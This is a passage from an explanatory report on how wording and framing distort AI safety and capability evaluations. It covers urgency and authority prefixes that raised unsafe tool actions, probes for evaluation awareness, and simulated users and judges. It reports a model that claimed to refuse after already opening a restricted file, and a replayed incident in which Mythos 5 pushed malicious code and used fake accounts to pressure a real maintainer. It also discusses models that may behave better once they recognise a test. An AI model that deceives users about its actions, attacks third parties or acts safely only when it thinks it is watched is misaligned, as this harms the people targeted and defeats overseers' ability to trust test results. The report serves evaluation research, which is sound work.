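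Harmful actions are also rare, so a shift that would look trivial in an accuracy score can matter a lot. Few people would care if a new template lowered accuracy from 82% to 80.5%. But if it raised the rate of unsafe actions by the same 1.5 points, from 0.5% to 2%, a company running a million tasks could expect 20,000 unsafe actions instead of 5,000.

Testers also can't always tell whether two wordings make the same request. A supervisor's approval can be a good reason for a model to do an unusual but harmless task, but not to copy somebody's private files. Before comparing rates, testers have to decide which differences in wording should leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

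### Six forms of the same request

An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by opening files or posting messages. Kim (2026), in *Same Intent, Different Actions*, adapted 52 harmful tasks from an existing test set into Korean and paired each with a harmless task on a related topic. Every task came in six forms. The neutral form was the bare request, and the other five put a fixed prefix in front of it. Three Qwen 3 models attempted each task three times with simulated tools, which makes 156 attempts per form. These are the percentages of attempts at harmful tasks in which a model's tool calls broke a safety rule:

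| Form of the request | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 14B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Polite | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Indirect | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Authority | 1.9 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Urgency | 5.8 | 10.3 | 15.4 |
| User takes responsibility | 0.6 | 4.5 | 6.4 |

Urgency gave the highest rate for all three models. Politeness made little difference, sometimes raising the rate and sometimes lowering it. When the models could only reply in text, without tools, the scoring program found no unsafe replies in any form. Tests of text alone can therefore miss the problem entirely. In one attempt, Qwen 3 8B told the user it couldn't carry out the request, although it had already opened a restricted file.

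The table doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the models also received a label naming the form of each harmful request. The urgency and authority prefixes also told the model to skip or postpone procedural checks. Kim therefore ran another experiment with versions that lacked this instruction, and compared each with a neutral prefix of similar length. These are the results for urgency:

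| Model | Unsafe, urgency | Unsafe, neutral prefix | Tasks worse with urgency | Tasks worse with neutral prefix | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.7% | 2.6% | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 5.1% | 1.9% | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.3% | 6.4% | 6 | 4 | 0.75 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the test had little chance of detecting one. Like McNemar's test, it counts only the tasks whose results differ. Each of the two smaller models had three such tasks, so the p-value could not have been lower than 0.25. Only the authority comparison with Qwen 3 14B had a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.031), and a simple correction for the experiment's six comparisons raises it to about 0.19.

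For Qwen 3 32B, the rate of unsafe actions also varied between prompts with no added urgency, from 5.1% with no prefix to 6.4% and 9.0% with the two neutral prefixes. This spread of almost four points is twice the gap between urgency and its control, although some of it may be chance. The control for urgency also asks the model to review the request calmly, which might make the model more careful. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that unsafe actions vary with the prompt, but only weak evidence that urgency is responsible.

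Kim also argues that different forms expose different unsafe tasks. For Qwen 3 32B, the milder authority prefix led to unsafe actions in 12 of the 52 tasks, and the other three prefixes in the control experiment added nine more. But using four prefixes also quadruples the number of attempts. Only 15 of the 36 attempts at the first 12 tasks were unsafe, so at least nine of those tasks produced an unsafe action in just one of three attempts. More attempts with the same prefix would probably have exposed new unsafe tasks too.

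A low rate of unsafe actions can also mean that a model hardly acts at all. Qwen 3 8B took no unsafe actions when requests were neutral, but it also completed only 11.5% of the harmless tasks, compared with 67.3% when requests were polite. It may have been ineffective rather than cautious. The same explanation doesn't work for Qwen 3 32B, which completed the fewest harmless tasks (29.5%) and took the most unsafe actions when requests were urgent.

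### How a prompt gives itself away as a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its safety score will overstate how safely it behaves in ordinary use. A test's wording can help the model recognise it, because few real users write four lettered options or prescribe the last line of the reply. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which strong models distinguished records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, a model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, and people would do so about 92% of the time.

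Some researchers look for awareness of being tested inside the model with a probe, a simple program that learns to sort the model's activations into two classes. They usually train it on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages. If it sorts new examples correctly, they take this as a sign that the model represents the difference between a test and real use. But benchmark questions are also formatted differently from chat messages, so the probe may have learned only to detect the formatting.

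Devbunova separated the two explanations with a 2×2 design, which crosses the context of a prompt (test or ordinary use) with its format (benchmark or free-form). A language model rewrote ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For tests in conversational form, the study used the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark. The standard probe learned from the usual two kinds of prompt, and the paired probe from all four. Both worked on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. These are the percentages of prompts that each probe labelled as tests:

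| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines of test dialogues | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe evidently sorted prompts by format, and register had almost no effect. It labelled practically none of the ordinary free-form requests as tests when they were reworded in an academic tone. Among requests in benchmark format, academic wording slightly lowered the share labelled as tests, from 94–95% to 88–91%.

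It is debatable whether the 94.5% are errors. A person who received a question with four lettered options would also guess that it came from an exam, and nothing in the text reveals that it was based on a real user's request. The result still shows that a high score for such a probe is poor evidence of anything beyond sensitivity to format.

The paired probe's success is hard to interpret too. Devbunova tested it on new examples from the same four collections used to train it, so it may only have learned to recognise each collection. It labelled every opening line of a dialogue correctly, even though these lines contain little that would reveal a test.

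Neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as a test. This is one more reason not to rely on such probes in safety work to determine whether a model recognises a safety test. The study also covers only one fairly small model, and a stronger one might detect subtler clues.

### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Probes and directions also depend on the sentences that tell the model whether it is being tested. Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical tasks. For each pair, he calculated the direction from ordinary use to the test in a model's activations and measured how well it separated 400 other prompts, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 0.5 (perfect separation).

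Other researchers have used such scores to ask whether larger models are more aware of tests. Here are the scores of four Qwen 2.5 models with one test framing, which describes a trial under human supervision, and three descriptions of ordinary use:

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
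| A model behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who picked the job would conclude that awareness grows with model size, while one who picked the chat would conclude the opposite. The trend in the chat row comes entirely from the smallest model, since the other three score nearly the same. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

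Correlations over four models are often noise. Noël checked for this by splitting the 400 prompts in half and calculating the trend for each pair of framings on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, so the trend depends mostly on the framing rather than on which prompts were in the set.

Differences between the four models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. With one pair of framings, the reliability coefficient was 0.018. Adding unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while adding unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. That is still below the conventional standard of 0.80 because models also react differently to particular items, so a tester comparing these four models would need more items as well as more framings.

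The 0.8% may partly reflect how similar the models are. Their scores, averaged over all the framings, differed by no more than 0.023. Noël calculates that about nine framings would reach 0.80 if models differed as much as published scores suggest. The four models are also small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Noël repeated the experiment on two other families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, which is still far from the frontier, and again found correlations from clearly negative to almost +1.

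The choice of framing may explain why published studies disagree. In 2025 Chaudhary and colleagues reported that awareness rises with size across 15 open models. In June 2026 Manek reported that it falls with size across 11 open models, and that the layer where awareness shows most clearly shifts with size. Both results on awareness and size fall inside Noël's own range. When Noël corrected for the practice of reporting the best layer, the correlation in the 2025 study fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. Manek's finding about layers looks weaker, because when Noël resampled the test items, the best layer typically moved across a quarter of the model's layers, and in one case across 83% of them.

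The 400 scoring prompts also have the flaw that Devbunova identified. The tests are multiple-choice questions and the ordinary prompts are real users' requests, so a program that only counts words can tell them apart almost perfectly. For example, "choice" points to a test and "write" to a real request. Noël also built directions from Manek's material with the labels shuffled, which removed any information about testing. These directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

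### Replaying a real attack

A more direct method is to change what a model knows about its situation and watch what it does. In July 2026, during a UK AISI hacking exercise with internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. As it did so, it described the people it was attacking as "personas". According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

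In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation to test whether better information would have stopped it. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading terms such as "persona", and then added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real.

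Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts with 16 clarifications, just as it did with none. If the attempts are independent, 25 out of 25 rules out a true rate below about 89%. A section that explicitly told the model not to attack worked much better, but the model still attacked in three of 25 attempts. (Such orders normally come from the user or developer. A model may give less weight to one in its own summary.)

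When the researchers stopped the task and questioned the model with about four clarifications in place, it already said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. A safety test based on these answers would have passed the model, even though it continued the attack in the same situation when it wasn't interrupted.

The number of models that show this gap depends on how the question is worded. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, Järviniemi and colleagues found clear evidence of the gap in just three.

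Unlike a change of tone, the clarifications add facts that should change the model's behaviour. The unchanged attack rate in the replay was therefore a failure, even though a score that stays the same across wordings is a good sign in an arithmetic test. A safety evaluation therefore needs some rewordings that should not change the model's behaviour, such as a polite version of a harmful request, and others that should, such as a statement that the target is real.

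Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% of runs or fewer, and GPT-5.5 never did. Yet GPT-5.5 had often continued the attack in the replay, though the two results aren't strictly comparable because the replay results also include preparations for an attack. Someone who saw only the new scenarios would have missed this behavior. When GPT-5.5 held back in them, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm.

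Evaluation awareness makes the progress since Mythos 5 hard to judge. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5's reasoning included the possibility that it was in an alignment test. The newer Anthropic models considered this much more often and hardly ever attacked. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of the runs in which it doesn't recognise the test, and never when it does. If it recognises 10% of the tests, the measured rate is 18%. If its successor recognises 80% of them and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 4%, although the new model is just as dangerous when it sees no sign of a test.

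Scoring the unrecognised runs separately would give 20% for both models in this example. In practice, a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what it recognises. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of cases, compared with 2% in its written reasoning. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

### What a score from one wording can support

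If a model takes an unsafe action under just one wording, that is enough to show that it will sometimes take that action. How well this predicts behaviour in real use depends on how realistic the test was and whether the model thought it was in a simulation. For example, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs in the 100 scenarios that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% figure is hard to apply to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated when they were real.

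Finding no unsafe actions in a test supports a much weaker conclusion than finding some. Qwen 3 8B took no unsafe actions in 52 tasks with neutral requests. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with an unsafe-action rate of up to 5.6% on new tasks of the same kind with neutral requests. It sets no limit on the rate for requests with a different tone or wording, and the same model's rate was 5.8% with urgent requests.

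Testing with one wording is also a weak basis for ranking models by safety. Qwen 3 32B had the highest rate of unsafe actions of Kim's three models when requests were neutral, but tied with the 8B model for the lowest when they were polite. Each rate comes from a handful of unsafe attempts, so chance may explain the change. Still, a tester with only the neutral results would have had no reason to suspect that the ranking was uncertain.

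An average over many wordings is also not enough if someone is deliberately looking for a wording that leads the model to act unsafely. Emotional wording can also make models refuse harmless requests more often, as the experiments on distress found, so a low rate of unsafe actions with one wording may come with many needless refusals. A score from neutral requests can support a claim such as "no unsafe actions in 52 tasks with neutral requests in Korean", but not the claim that the model is safe.

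## Tone in simulated users, human votes and AI judges

In most of the tests so far, the tester chose the wording of the requests, but in some evaluations a participant does. A simulated user, a language model playing a customer or patient, writes its own messages. On public ranking sites, people write the prompts and vote for the answer they prefer, and an answer's tone may influence their vote. When a model judges the answers, the tone and wording of its instructions can also affect the grades.

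### How people write to chatbots

A simulated user should write like a real one, but surveys disagree about how polite real users are. *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (Moore, 2026) reports a large polite majority. In Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, 44% of 2,000 respondents described themselves as polite, 25% said they were to the point and 7% said they were sometimes impolite. *Men insult AI bots* (heise online) describes a survey of 1,005 people by the German industry association Bitkom, which found that 6% had insulted their chatbot. But *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* (TechRadar) reports a survey by the company Tidio in which most people had sworn at a chatbot at least once.

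The surveys disagree partly because they asked different questions. Talker's respondents picked one description of themselves, so someone who says thank you every day and swears once a month would probably count as polite. Tidio counted anyone who had ever sworn, and it also found that users are often rude and kind in the same conversation.

The company Searchable analysed messages instead of surveying users. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reports that it found a third of US chatbot users had sworn at or insulted a model. The data were 8 million messages to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT from September 2025 to September 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026).

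A third of users could be abusive at some point in a year even if only 0.4% of messages contain an insult. If each user sends 100 messages, the chance that a user sends at least one insult is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 33%. The same applies to politeness. If 15% of messages contain a "please", "thanks" or "sorry", about 73% of conversations with eight user messages will contain at least one. A tester who made every simulated message polite because 70% of people say they are polite would therefore exaggerate how often users are polite. Both calculations treat messages as independent, though real insults probably come in bursts.

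*近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) reports that Searchable also found that users solved their problem 24% of the time when they insulted the model and 35% of the time when they didn't. This is weak evidence that insults make answers worse. Of the abusive messages, 52% were reactions to ignored instructions, wrong or invented answers, or misunderstandings, so conversations that are already going badly are more likely to contain insults. The prefix experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which questions get a rude prompt.

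Public collections of real conversations, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, let researchers study individual messages, although both come from people who used free research services and may not be typical. In these collections, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, found two habits that a carefully written template lacks. Users sometimes write extremely brief messages, like "Book train, 2", or send a message before they have finished typing it, like "I want to res".

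### Simulated customers on τ-bench

τ-bench (tau-bench) tests whether an agent can handle customer service for a shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer, following a written instruction such as to return an air purifier. The agent looks up orders and makes changes in a database, and a program then checks whether the database ends up in the right state.

Two studies replaced the simulated customers with people while keeping the agent the same. In the larger one, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2. These are the percentages of customer messages with each feature:

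| Feature | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Polite word such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Expression of uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Change of approach, such as "let's try…" | 8.4 | 19.1 |

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and a higher share with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" that makes agents look better than they are.

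Courtesy may have little to do with this, because simulators also provide information more readily than people do. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if available, the order number, one person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the customer, replied in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person needed eight. The simulated customer could well be easier to help even if both were equally polite.

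The other study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), tried to change politeness alone. It used GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer on 18 retail tasks. Polite words appeared in 39.2% of the simulated customers' messages and 19.9% of human ones. When the researchers told the simulator to use polite words at most once or twice per conversation, the agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level.

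Both changes could easily be chance. The researchers originally ran each task five times. If they did the same here, the drop amounts to three conversations out of 90. In other reruns they changed only the customer's name and city, and average success ranged from 47.8% to 55.6%. The difficulty levels are just as unstable, because a task's level is the number of successes in five attempts. If an agent completes a task half the time, two sets of five attempts will give different levels about 75% of the time. Even if it completes the task 90% of the time, the levels will differ 54% of the time. Eleven of the 18 levels changed, or 61%, which is about what one would expect without any change in politeness.

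A similar problem affects the study's comparison with people. Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks from each of the six success levels (0%, 20% and so on up to 100%), so the simulated success rate was 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with these participants on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, which the researchers interpret as a sign that simulation underestimates success on hard tasks. But an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five attempts about a third of the time. The agent probably failed some of those tasks by chance, and new simulated runs would also have produced some successes.

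The differences between groups of people don't depend on that selection. The success rate was 50.6% for white participants who mostly speak Standard American English and 39.4% for Black participants who mostly speak African American English. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Politeness can't explain it, since polite words appeared in 19.1% of the first group's messages and 19.7% of the second's. Using a single simulated customer would hide this gap, even if that customer were realistic on average.

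It is also hard to make a simulator more realistic by describing real customers to it. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and signs of emotion fell from 1.3% to 0.7% despite the instruction to show frustration. The gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers also widened.

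The human conversations are also an imperfect standard, because the participants were playing a role. They had no real parcel at stake, so they had less reason to get angry than a real customer. Zhou and colleagues' figures are still good evidence that simulators have a different manner from people, but neither study shows how much of the difference in success is due to tone.

### When the customer loses patience

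Shim and colleagues simulated four kinds of difficult customers. Some asked for services the agent couldn't provide, some strayed from the subject, some sent incomplete messages and some lost patience. The impatient ones could become angry when the agent reported a failure or hadn't solved the problem after receiving all the necessary information. They then insulted, threatened or hurried the agent, and stayed cynical for the rest of the conversation. A program made sure that difficult customers still provided every fact the agent needed.

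Five models served as agents on τ-bench and on MultiWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant booking tasks. Compared with cooperative customers, these are the average relative losses in success over the ten combinations of model and benchmark:

| Customer's behaviour | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Strays from the subject | 29.1% |
| Sends incomplete messages | 17.7% |
| Asks for unavailable services | 12.3% |
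| Loses patience | 10.6% |

The effects differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With impatient customers, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on τ-bench hardly changed (45.5% to 45.1%), while Llama 3.1 70B's on MultiWOZ fell from 62.6% to 47.5%, a larger drop than any of the other three behaviours caused.

All five models apologised far more often to impatient customers. Shim and colleagues suggest that these apologies contributed to the drop in performance. The agents had a limit of 30 steps per conversation, and an apology that didn't advance the task used up a step and gave the customer another reason to complain. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by preventing the apologies or raising the limit. In a service without such a limit, an apology might do little harm and even calm a real customer.

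The comparison may also understate the harm anger does. The simulated customers became angry only after a failure or delay, whereas they could digress without either, so an agent that worked quickly would meet little anger. To measure the effect of anger itself, an experimenter could make customers angry at the same point in every conversation, regardless of what the agent had done.

### Votes for a pleasant answer

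LMArena is a public website that ranks models by human votes. A visitor enters a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for ranking competitors from the results of their matches:

log(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = θ_A − θ_B

Each θ is a model's strength. If A's strength is 0.4 higher than B's, A should win about 60% of their contests. LMArena fits all the strengths at once, choosing the values that best predict the votes, and rescales them into ratings.

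A model can gain strength in this regression by answering correctly, but also by writing at length, using headings or sounding cheerful. In August 2024 the site, then called Chatbot Arena, introduced style control, which adds such features to the regression:

log(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + … + γₘzₘ

Each *z* is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on the votes. For length, the difference is divided by the total length, so answers of 600 and 400 tokens give (600 − 400) / (600 + 400) = 0.2. The site then rescales the differences to make their effects comparable. The first version covered length, headings, bold text and lists.

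Length had by far the largest effect (γ = 0.249). If two models were equally strong, a typical advantage in length would therefore raise the wordier model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. With style control, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. Its answers were long, enthusiastic and full of emojis, and LMArena said that their style and tone had been an important factor. The version Meta released publicly ranked far lower. LMArena then introduced sentiment control, which adds the number of emojis and the answer's sentiment to the regression. A language model classifies the sentiment of each answer into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. Later in 2025, LMArena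 made the style-controlled ranking its default.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and A's answers are always one unit more cheerful. The log-odds of 60% are 0.405, equivalent to 70 points on LMArena's scale. If the effect of cheerfulness (its γ) is 0.2, cheerfulness accounts for about half of A's lead. The remaining difference in strength is 0.205, or 36 points, so A's expected share of votes would be 55% if both models were equally cheerful.

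The votes between A and B alone could not produce that 0.2. If A is always more cheerful than B by the same amount, there is no way to separate the effect of its cheerfulness from the effect of its strength. The effect of cheerfulness has to be estimated from models whose answers vary in cheerfulness, and this only works if the effect is the same for A.

The controls also adjust only for what they measure, and sentiment is a poor measure of tone in answers, as it is in prompts. A considerate explanation of a serious diagnosis may be scored as negative, and "Great question!" followed by a mistake may be scored as positive. An answer that solves a problem may also sound more positive than one that admits failure, so sentiment control may remove some of the credit for solving it. Length control has the same weakness when an answer is longer because it is more complete.

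A more basic objection is that a pleasant tone is part of what voters want. Someone asking for help with a condolence letter may reasonably prefer the warmer of two equally accurate answers. If the ranking is meant to predict which model people will enjoy using, removing the effect of warmth makes the ranking less accurate.

This is a good argument for publishing the uncontrolled ranking, but not for treating it as a ranking of accuracy. Voters often can't check an answer about law or medicine, so they may vote for a wrong answer because it is confident and friendly. Someone choosing a model for companionship has good reason to use the uncontrolled ranking, but someone choosing one for tax advice should prefer the controlled ranking and also look at tests with known answers. The gap between a model's positions in the two rankings shows how much of its popularity depends on the measured features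 of style.

### The wording of grading instructions

The models that play customers can also grade the agents. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings of conversations with the human participants' ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 steps higher for human-likeness on a three-step scale, but slightly lower for completing the task. A judge model may avoid the errors of rigid answer matching, but its ratings reflect its own standards, which may depend on the wording of the grading instructions.

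In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) explains why the usual checks can miss this. He had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten points. Zhu constructed the answers, so he knew which points each one contained. In the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present. He tested only one version of the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether stricter wording would have made the judge less lenient.

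A common reliability statistic, which measures how consistently the checklist points rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. The low value therefore reflects the set of answers and checklists, not the judge's reliability, since a perfect judge would have scored just as low. Repeating the grading doesn't show whether the judge is accurate either. In a pilot with 20 answers, the judge gave identical scores both times, which would also happen if it were consistently wrong.

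Zhu proposes giving the judge the same answers and checklist with several phrasings of the instructions. He demonstrated the method only with simulated scores, for 210 answers and three phrasings. The dependability of a score from one phrasing is

dependability = V / (V + W + E)

where V is the variance between answers, W is the variance between phrasings and E is the remaining error. It is a version of the reliability coefficient for levels instead of rankings, so a phrasing that makes the judge stricter with every answer counts as error. These are averages over 200 simulated studies, with V close to 1:

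| Simulated case | W | E | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing has no effect | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.916 |
| Small effect | 0.039 | 0.090 | 0.886 |
| Large effect | 0.365 | 0.090 | 0.721 |
| Judge never varies with a given phrasing | 0.177 | 0.000 | 0.865 |

Repeated grading would miss the case in the last row, where the judge is perfectly consistent under the same instructions but its scores shift when the instructions change. Three phrasings give only a rough estimate of that shift. The average in this case was 0.865, but the middle 90% of the simulated studies ranged from 0.667 to 0.988.

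Zhu chose the size of each effect, so the table shows what his method could detect, not how much phrasing affects any real judge. In the large-effect case, a typical change of phrasing moves every score by about 0.6 of the standard deviation between answers. If half of the answers pass with one phrasing and the scores follow a bell curve, only about 28% would pass with a phrasing that much stricter, though the ranking of the models could stay the same.

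Dependability falls when the answers are similar in quality, just as closely matched models are harder to rank reliably. In the small-effect case, reducing V from about 1 to 0.25 would lower dependability from 0.89 to 0.66. Zhu therefore criticises Choi and colleagues (2026), who tested judges with several versions of a prompt and took a related reliability figure below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. The same judge could pass that threshold when the answers vary in quality and fail it when they are similar.

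## Methods for controlling and reporting the effect of wording

In any test, the tester has to decide which items the model should get in which wordings. Grading with several phrasings, as Zhu proposes for judge models, is one answer. A tester with 500 items and 20 acceptable wordings of the request has 10,000 possible prompts, and can send all of them or only some.

### Six designs

| Design | Calls per model | What the tester can estimate | What stays unknown |
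|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed wording | 500 | The score in that wording | The effect of every other wording |
| Matched pairs | 1,000 | The effect of one change of wording | The effect of the other 18 wordings |
| A random wording for each item | 500 | The average over the 20 wordings | Which wordings help and which items depend on them |
| Every item in every wording | 10,000 | Each wording's score and each item's sensitivity | The effect of wordings outside the 20 |
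| Wordings sampled from real users | 500 to 10,000, plus the cost of collecting them | The average over real ways of asking | The effect of wording alone, if the users also asked for different things |
| Rewriting all requests into one style | 500 to 10,000, plus as many calls for rewriting | The score of the rewriter and the model together | How the model handles the original wording |

When a tester uses one fixed wording, every model receives the same prompts. This takes little effort and lets the tester compare new results with old ones from the same template, but the results apply only to that template.

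In a matched-pair design, the model receives each item in two wordings, for example with and without an insult. This makes the comparison much more precise because it removes differences in difficulty between items. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 items correctly in either wording, and 10% of the items are right in one wording and wrong in the other. The standard error of the difference is then 1.4 points. If each wording had its own 500 items, the standard error would be 2.5 points, and reducing it to 1.4 would take 3,200 calls instead of 1,000. The result applies only to the two wordings tested, so a study of rudeness in general needs many pairs of wordings.

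Drawing a wording at random for each item takes no more model calls than using one wording throughout. The tester should assign each of 20 wordings to 25 items and send every model the same combinations. If wordings typically move a model's score by 2 points, using 20 wordings instead of one reduces the error that wording adds to the estimated average from 2 points to 0.45. If the choice of items adds an error of 1.8 points, the total error falls from 2.7 points to 1.8.

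This design gives almost no information about the individual wordings, though. A score based on 25 items has a standard error of 8 points. The 20 scores would therefore spread by about 8.0 points if wording had no effect and about 8.2 points if it had the effect just described, a difference too small to detect.

The fully crossed design, which runs every item in every wording, reveals the differences between wordings. Its 10,000 calls barely improve the estimate of the average score over what 500 calls would give, because the 500 items are the same. The other 9,500 calls provide a score for each wording, a list of the items that depend on wording, and the number of items that the model gets right in every wording. Separating the effect of wording on single items from chance also takes repeated runs, and running the full design twice requires 20,000 calls.

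A sensible compromise is to test only some of the items in every wording. If the tester sends 100 randomly chosen items in all 20 wordings and the other 400 in one random wording each, the test takes 2,400 calls. The tester can use the 100 items to measure how much the answers depend on wording, while the other 400 help make the average more precise.

All of these designs depend on how the tester chooses the 20 wordings. Sampling them from real conversations keeps the tester's habits out of the choice, but a small sample can easily miss a less common style. If 5% of users write in a particular style, 20 random wordings will include no examples of it 36% of the time. The tester can avoid this by drawing a set number of wordings from each style and weighting the results by how common each style is. A harder problem is that real users rarely ask benchmark questions, so someone has to either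 write an answer key for the users' own questions or rewrite the benchmark's questions in the users' style, which again risks changing the content.

The last design changes the system instead of the test by having a program or a second model rewrite every request in the same neutral style before the main model receives it. "Answer this, idiot" and "would you be so kind" both become a plain question. This can remove most of the effect of tone, but it doubles the number of calls, and the rewriter may drop a detail such as "for an adult". It may also remove signs of urgency or distress that should affect the model's answer. The resulting score is valid only for products that rewrite their users' requests in the same way, because the rewriter is part of the system being tested.

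### How many wordings are enough

A tester who averages over wordings has to decide how many to use. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, give a recipe with four steps:

1. Choose a margin of error and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. They suggest one percentage point and 10%.
2. Define the set of acceptable prompts, for instance by listing paraphrases of the instructions, ways of labelling the options and uses of white space.
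3. Run one reference model on many of these prompts (they used 100). Then draw smaller groups from them and find the smallest group size whose mean and variance usually stay within the margin of those for all 100.
4. Test every model on that number of random prompts, and publish the median and the spread as well as the average.

They applied it to five models, with Llama 3.3 70B as the reference. These are the results for GPQA Diamond. The last column is a rough calculation from the published variances, and gives the number of prompts that would keep the average within one point of its true value 95% of the time, which is about what the third step demands:

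| Model | Average score | Typical deviation between prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 47% | 1.7 points | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43% | 2.0 points | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 3.0 points | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 3.2 points | 39 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 29% | 7.1 points | 196 |

The number of prompts needed grows with the square of the deviation, so a number that suits the reference model can be far too small for another. Lior and colleagues found that the number needed for a small Llama model was a safe upper limit for a larger one, but DeepSeek V3 would need about five times as many prompts as Llama 3.3 70B.

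The third step also underestimates the number of prompts needed when the deviation is large. It treats the average over the trial's 100 prompts as the true value, and it draws the smaller groups from the same 100. A group of all 100 therefore shows no error, so the recipe can never give a number above 100. For DeepSeek V3, it would give about 66 prompts instead of 196. If the recipe's result is a large fraction of the prompts in the trial, the trial was too small.

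Reaching a one-point margin with 39 prompts also takes 19,500 calls per model on a 500-item benchmark, if each prompt is run on every item. Lior and colleagues accept a wider margin when the budget is smaller. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, a two-point margin needs only a quarter as many prompts.

### Predicting the answers to unsent prompts

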